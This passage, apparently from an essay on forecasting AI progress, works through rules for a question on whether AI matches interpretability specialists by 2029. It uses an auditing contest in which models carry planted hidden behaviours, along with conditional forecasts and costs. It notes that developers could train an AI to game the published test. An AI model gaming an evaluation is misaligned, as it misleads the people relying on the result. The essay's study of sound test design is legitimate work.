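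Suppose that in 2029 the AI identifies 24 of the 30 planted behaviours in Part A, a success rate of 80% against the specialists' 60%. In Part B it carries out its projects competently but chooses dull research questions, and it wins only five of the 20 pairs. The forecasting question resolves as no, although Part A alone would have produced a yes. This is the right answer because the milestone covers whole projects, and choosing the research question is part of a project. The panel should still publish both results, since a company that wants help with auditing may care only about Part A.

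The verdict in this case depends on reviewers' opinions about which questions matter, and those opinions could turn out to be wrong ten years later. The panel could partly check its diagnosis by having the AI repeat some projects with questions that specialists chose. If the AI then won about half the pairs, its choice of questions was probably the problem.

In a different scenario for 2029, a company finds in its own blind review that an unreleased model's interpretability projects are as good as its staff's, but it won't show the projects to anyone. The panel has tested a weaker public model, which won six pairs. Sarma and colleagues observe that companies hold the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, and suggest that they share it with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. If the company let the panel inspect the projects in confidence,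 the draft rules would allow a yes. If it refused, the question would resolve as no, although a clairvoyant would know that AI had reached parity.

Voiding the question instead would be worse, because any company could then cancel it with an announcement. But the headline needs to change. Under the Metaculus moderators' checklist, a headline should not make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria, and parity meets these criteria only if the panel can observe it. A more accurate headline is "Will an independent test show, by December 31, 2029, that an AI system matches the median interpretability specialist?"

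The field could also abandon the methods on the list. Google DeepMind's team already has, as it explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still reported new work on sparse autoencoders in June, but Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Methods like that could replace many of those on a list from early 2027.

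Suppose that by 2029 only four of the 20 specialists have used a listed method in the past year, and developers have also stopped training AI to use the listed methods. The AI identifies 20% of the planted behaviours and the specialists 35%. The gap is five points wider than the rules allow, so the AI fails Part A. In Part B, where everyone uses current methods, the AI wins 11 pairs. Part A lapses because fewer than a quarter of the specialists have used a listed method, so the question resolves as yes. Without that clause, methods that hardly anyone used would have decided the result. If a fifth specialist had used a listed method, the question would have resolved as no, but forecasters can at least see this from the beginning. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens, because they can affect forecasts that people have already made.

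### Testing whether the narrow milestone predicts the general one

The three questions become more useful when forecasters also answer conditional questions linking them, such as how likely one outcome is given another. METR's pilot with experts and superforecasters used conditional questions to find out which results would change people's minds. If the questions are later resolved, the answers could also show whether people were right to change their minds.

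The general question includes interpretability, so its answer would tend to match the answer to the interpretability question even if the fields were unrelated. The conditional questions should therefore cover only the other seven fields. One is "If the interpretability question resolves as yes, will AI match specialists in the other seven fields by the end of 2031?" The other is the same but begins "If the interpretability question resolves as no". Only the question whose condition is met resolves, and the other is void.

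Let *I* be a yes for interpretability and *G* parity in the other seven fields. A consistent set of forecasts satisfies

P(*G*) = P(*I*) × P(*G* if *I*) + (1 − P(*I*)) × P(*G* if not *I*)

Suppose two forecasters both put *I* at 50% and *G* at 30%. One thinks the fields are closely linked and gives *G* a 50% chance after a yes for interpretability and 10% after a no. The other thinks interpretability is irrelevant and gives 30% in both cases. Their unconditional forecasts are identical, so only the conditional questions reveal the disagreement. Their forecasts imply these probabilities:

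| What happens | Fields linked | Fields unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in interpretability and in the other seven fields | 25% | 15% |
| Parity in interpretability only | 25% | 35% |
| Parity in the other seven fields only | 5% | 15% |
| Neither | 45% | 35% |

If AI reaches parity in both, an observer who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the first a 63% chance (25 out of 40). This is a modest change, and a single pair of verdicts can't produce a much larger one. Using the LLM question in the same way could add evidence, and would also show which narrow milestone is the better early indicator. Field-by-field results would help too, but the panels would have to keep going after the first failure. Ten such results would provide less evidence than ten independent ones, because all the fields depend on many of the same models.

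Conditional forecasts can also connect a precise question to a vague one. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* proposes using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) to measure how relevant a rigorous question is to what decision-makers want to know. Ord's threshold could be part of such a network. Nobody could resolve it, but forecasters could state how much a yes on the interpretability question would raise their probability that the threshold is reached by 2035. If they said "hardly at all", even a well-written interpretability question would be a poor guide to that danger.

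### What exact rules cost

At $150 an hour, the specialists' three months of work in all eight fields would cost about $12.5 million. That excludes the auditing contest, the computing and the reviewers. If each reviewer needed only 2.2 hours per project, as Bai and colleagues' experts did, three reviewers would spend a total of 264 hours on each field's 40 projects.

The expense can change what people are forecasting. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about when AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so the answer depended on whether anybody with money and skill would bother to enter, and hardly at all on the game's difficulty. A forecast about interpretability could likewise become a forecast about funding. Voiding the question if no round takes place protects the forecasters' scores but leaves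 everyone without an answer. Asking separately whether a round will take place would at least keep the two uncertainties apart.

Long rules also drive people away or confuse them. The survey question that titotal criticised was three and a half pages long, and a superforecaster who took part admitted misreading it. On the other hand, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on the exchange Kalshi in which many traders lost real money. It also contains the reply that many people wouldn't make the effort if every site demanded Metaculus' level of precision. A question with exact rules and nine forecasters may produce a less reliable probability than a looser question with 900 forecasters.

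Publishing the rules also lets developers train for the test. A company that wanted the publicity of a yes could build hundreds of models with planted behaviours for its AI to practise on, or train the AI to write the kind of paper that reviewers like. The panel can make this harder by building its 30 models after the AI's training has ended and keeping their behaviours secret, but it can't prevent it altogether. If an AI passed because of special preparation, the verdict would be wrong. It would also reveal little about the other seven fields, so forecasts that relied on the link between the fields would fail as well.
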